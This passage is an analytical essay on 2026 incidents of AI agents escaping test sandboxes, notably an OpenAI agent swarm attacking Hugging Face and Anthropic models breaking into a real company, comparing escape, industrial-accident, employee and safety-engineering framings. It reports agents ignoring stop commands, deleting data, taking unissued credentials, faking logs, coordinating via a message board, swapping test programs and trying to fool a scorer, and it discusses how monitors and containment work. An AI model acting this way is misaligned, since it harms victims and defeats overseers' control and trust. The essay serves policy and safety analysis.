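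David Krueger, founder of the organisation Evitable, gave three more examples that spring in *Rogue AI is already here* (2026) and treated them as a pattern. One agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, another deleted a Meta safety director's emails while ignoring her commands to stop, and a third diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The incidents may share a cause in how the agents behaved, but stronger containment would not have saved the emails, because the agent needed access to the inbox to do its job.

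An agent can also escape its sandbox without harming anyone. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, mentions an episode in which Claude Mythos Preview broke out because a simulated user had told it to, and then did not hack any third party. A count of escapes would include that episode but leave out the deleted database.

Even so, a wall has a great advantage over an instruction because it does not depend on the agent's judgement. Sridhar Iyer of the networking company Versa told Kahn and Forlini that security controls "must remain external to the model". Several agents argued themselves out of a rule against using the internet, but they could not have gone online if their network had no connection to it.

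The same principle works in an office if people build many small walls around the things an agent should not touch, instead of the escape picture's one big wall around the agent. For example, a company can keep the live database separate from the test copy, or give an agent an account that can read files but not delete them.

Containment has limits against a capable agent. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their testing environments, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox that failed, while Khlaaf says a typical security engineer would not have called it a sandbox. Both could be right, since a sandbox can pass its tests and still be a poor choice for agents trained to hack, particularly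 if it contains a relay to the internet.

### The keeper

In an escape story, the keeper's mistake is to look away at the wrong moment. The companies' explanations differed from this and from each other. According to Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Sam Altman described an "unprecedented" incident caused by rogue agents, while Anthropic blamed human error involving an evaluation partner.

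Much of what went wrong happened before there was any model behavior to monitor. Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* lists OpenAI's decisions to build a system with these capabilities, to set the test's conditions and objectives, and not to switch on its safeguards. Anthropic and its contractor misunderstood each other about the internet connection. The hacking test that OpenAI used contained many tasks without a solution. Cotra said the test's creators put the share at roughly 30% to 40%. That is higher than the 22% of tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved, so models may have found some of the answers by cheating.

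The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, also wants Congress to look beyond the agents. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, published the day before Hawley's hearing on rogue AI, Toh (2026) advised the government to evaluate "systemic failures" with a view to meaningful regulation. Six days later, in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) added that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Both recommendations fit the evidence, since the break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's victims all began in tests that the public could not see. Toh's use of "Rogue AI Agents" in a title shows that a writer can use the phrase without blaming the agents.

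Covino and colleagues suggest questions that would put such an inquiry into practice. They would ask every major developer how often in the past year its agents had:

- obtained credentials that nobody had issued to them
- disabled or evaded monitoring
- changed their own permissions

They would also ask which company systems, if compromised, would let internal models influence the training or safety testing of a future model. Only some of the answers would involve a broken barrier.

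The escape picture is right that vigilance matters. An OpenAI team saw the first signs of trouble in late May, early enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

Good monitoring is also harder than it sounds. METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They do not think it held anything back, but Cotra said it would have been very hard for them to tell. Still, flagging an agent that is openly planning a break-in is much easier than reconstructing what 1,200 agents did over five days, and OpenAI found its monitors very effective at flagging when it tried them on the incident afterwards. Kahn therefore goes too far in taking the investigators' trouble with AI analysis as a sign that monitoring a model's written reasoning may not be an effective defence.

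### The outside world

The escape picture hides weaknesses that existed before the agents got out, because it assumes that the outside world was safe until then. Once the agents could run commands at Hugging Face, they relied mainly on exposed login details, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. The recommended fixes are old ones: least privilege, short-lived credentials, and monitoring of machine accounts. A human criminal could have found the 14 exposed logins before any agent did, or guessed the weak passwords at Anthropic's victims.

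According to SANS, the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, but its methods were not. This is mostly fair, but the agents also used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, which the company could not have been expected to fix beforehand. Weak security outside affects how much harm an agent can do once it is loose, but it doesn't excuse whoever let the agent loose.

Defenders also need AI models that will help them. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because American models kept blocking its requests. The company's chief executive told Kahn and Forlini that analysing an attack looks a lot like preparing one.

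### Recapture

In one sense, recapture was never in doubt. *On the Loose* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) points out that the agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout, so someone could have unplugged the right machines.

Shutting down an agent does not undo what it has already done. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, where anyone could have downloaded it. The company can take down the dataset, but not any copies other people have made. Other damage also has to be repaired separately, for example by restoring a deleted database from a backup or replacing stolen passwords.

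It also does not remove what agents leave for each other. Agents in the first group had tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones, but the investigators did not see them succeed. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found the old message board, built on the first group's work and made the swap.

The first group may have stopped for some reason other than being caught. Kahn reports that many of the agents attacking Hugging Face ceased to exist for reasons the investigators could not determine. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI ended their test runs without realising what the agents were doing.

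Locking the main model away also made it harder to learn why the agents broke the rules. Cotra wanted to know whether they did so because their tasks were impossible or because the subject was hacking. She suspected the impossible tasks, partly because OpenAI had described an agent that broke out of its containment during a biology task for which it lacked a working tool. The obvious experiment was to give the same model different impossible tasks, but nobody could run it because OpenAI had shut the model down. The preservation rule in the AI Kill Switch Act would keep the evidence, but investigators would also need a safe way to use it.

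Being able to stop an agent is still essential because it limits further damage. It would matter far more if Cotra's hidden operation happened, because the company would then have to find every copy before it could stop them all.

### What the picture leaves out

A prisoner normally knows where the wall is, but Anthropic had told its models they were offline, so they did not know they were online. An agent with that false belief can do harm without wanting to escape. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* still counts the case as unauthorised, and compares it with OpenAI's because the model kept going after its own reasoning had identified a problem. The false belief therefore explains how the trouble started better than why it continued.

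OpenAI's agents also had a false belief, which may have done Hugging Face a great deal of harm. Within an hour of the message board's creation, one agent had proposed a way to work out the answer to any task in the test, and within four hours another had checked the method against a genuine solution. But the agents wrongly expected the scorer to reject such answers and spent the next five days looking for ways to fool it. Stronger containment would not have corrected this belief, but the belief might have been harmless if the agents could have reported a task as impossible without being penalized.

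The escape picture also leaves out training. Developers form much of an agent's will during training, whereas the captive in a story already has a will of its own. In an example from OpenAI, an agent in training had to recreate a software package. It used an unknown flaw in the testing interface to copy the original, considered whether this was allowed, concluded "We just need solve. Fine," and received a high reward.

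Developers can't simply remove persistence, because customers pay for it. Cotra pointed out that an agent which tried hard only when it believed it was in training would be useless, so a company would train it again until it also tried hard on real work. Teaching an agent when to stop is harder, and is now one of the aims of OpenAI's training.

### Three other pictures

The alternatives each describe the same event differently. The table applies them to the runs in which Anthropic's Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that had the same name as a fictional target.

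| Picture | Who or what failed | First repair |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | The wall, and whoever was guarding it | A stronger sandbox |
| Industrial accident | Anthropic and its contractor, as operators of something dangerous | An independent inspection before each test |
| Employee with too much authority | The agent, and the manager who gave it a vague brief and open access | A written scope and narrower access |
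| Safety engineering | The whole arrangement, which gave nobody correct information about the connection | Checks that show people and models what is really connected |

Khlaaf prefers a comparison with industrial accidents. She has worked on nuclear plant audits, and said that a reaction can get out of control, as at Chernobyl, without anyone concluding that the plant is "super intelligent". She wants compulsory audits by people the company does not choose, with access to everything they need. Kahn quotes Peter Wildeford, who made a similar comparison with aviation and said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation.

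This picture puts the duty on the operator, and it applies whether or not the agents had intentions. It also matches the Cisco Talos newsletter's preferred comparison, a chemical leak. But unlike a chemical, an agent can study an inspector's methods and lay traps. Engineers can design a reactor building to withstand a specified accident, but an agent may look for ways to cause one they didn't plan for. The picture also suggests a few large sites with licensed operators, which fits AI developers fairly well but not the thousands of firms that use their agents.

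Those firms may learn more from comparing an agent to an employee. Many security experts advise companies to treat agents like potentially rogue staff, with strict access controls and live network monitoring. Kahn finds this more sensible than reading a model's thoughts. Covino and colleagues want developers to report on internal models' "means, motives, and opportunities". An essay in Common Dreams recommends that incident reports record what permissions an agent had. The employee comparison covers the deleted emails and databases, which the escape picture misses.

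But an agent has no career or liberty to lose, and it may lack an employee's common sense. Lieu imagines sending his son for milk with $4 when the price has risen to $5. The boy comes home without milk rather than robbing a bank. Agents are also much more alike than employees are. Patel argued that many copies of one model, in the same situation and with the same instructions, are "like one guy, really". A rule that two people must approve a payment protects much less if both approvals come from the same model. Managers can't read their employees' minds, but they can often read an agent's written reasoning, and that advantage is worth keeping while it lasts.

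Safety engineers look at accidents more broadly. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will fail however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and too quickly for anyone to intervene. The engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, in which accidents often happen because whoever controls a process is mistaken about its state and nothing corrects the mistake. Perrow's theory fits the package relay that became both a message board and a way out, and Leveson's fits Anthropic's case, in which the company, the contractor and the models could all act on the mistaken assumption that the machines were offline.

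The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's idea to the Hugging Face attack and compares the attack with the Morris worm. In November 1988, a graduate student released a program meant to measure the size of the network that became the internet. A bug made it spread out of control to some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of those connected. The incident led to the first national computer emergency response team, which began with four part-time workers. A wider network of teams took more than a decade to build.

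The article concludes that societies may reasonably accept such accidents if redesigning the technology would cost more, and that they should treat accidents they can understand as "a gift". Perrow had almost the opposite purpose, which was to get people to consider redesigning or abandoning the most dangerous systems. It is also easier to call an accident a gift if it didn't harm you, and Hugging Face and the other victims had no say in whether to accept the harm.

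Calling the attack a normal accident is too kind to OpenAI. Perrow's theory is most convincing when operators have no time to understand what is happening, but OpenAI had about six weeks between the first warning and the attack. Leveson's approach handles ignored warnings better because it examines how information reaches the people who can act on it. It can also account for an agent that fakes its logs, as long as the analyst considers whether a component might be lying. But it does not settle who should be held liable, because when a whole arrangement fails, everyone in it can blame someone else.

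### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, use "normal" differently from Perrow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being like a "separate species". They use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future, and to recommend how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and do not think staying in control requires drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

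They were not writing about the events of 2026, which support the three claims to different degrees. The description fits most of the remedies, since least privilege and network isolation long predate language models. It fits the agents' behaviour less well, because ordinary tools do not recruit each other or fake their own records. The prediction still stands, since a better-run test would probably have kept the agents under control, but it becomes less reliable as agents get better at finding gaps. The prescription may hold up best, because a company can accept that it must control an agent and answer for what the agent does, even if "tool" is an incomplete description.

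Calling AI normal is risky because people may keep using routines that were safe for weaker models. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that the field had done it for years. But the models had become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems.
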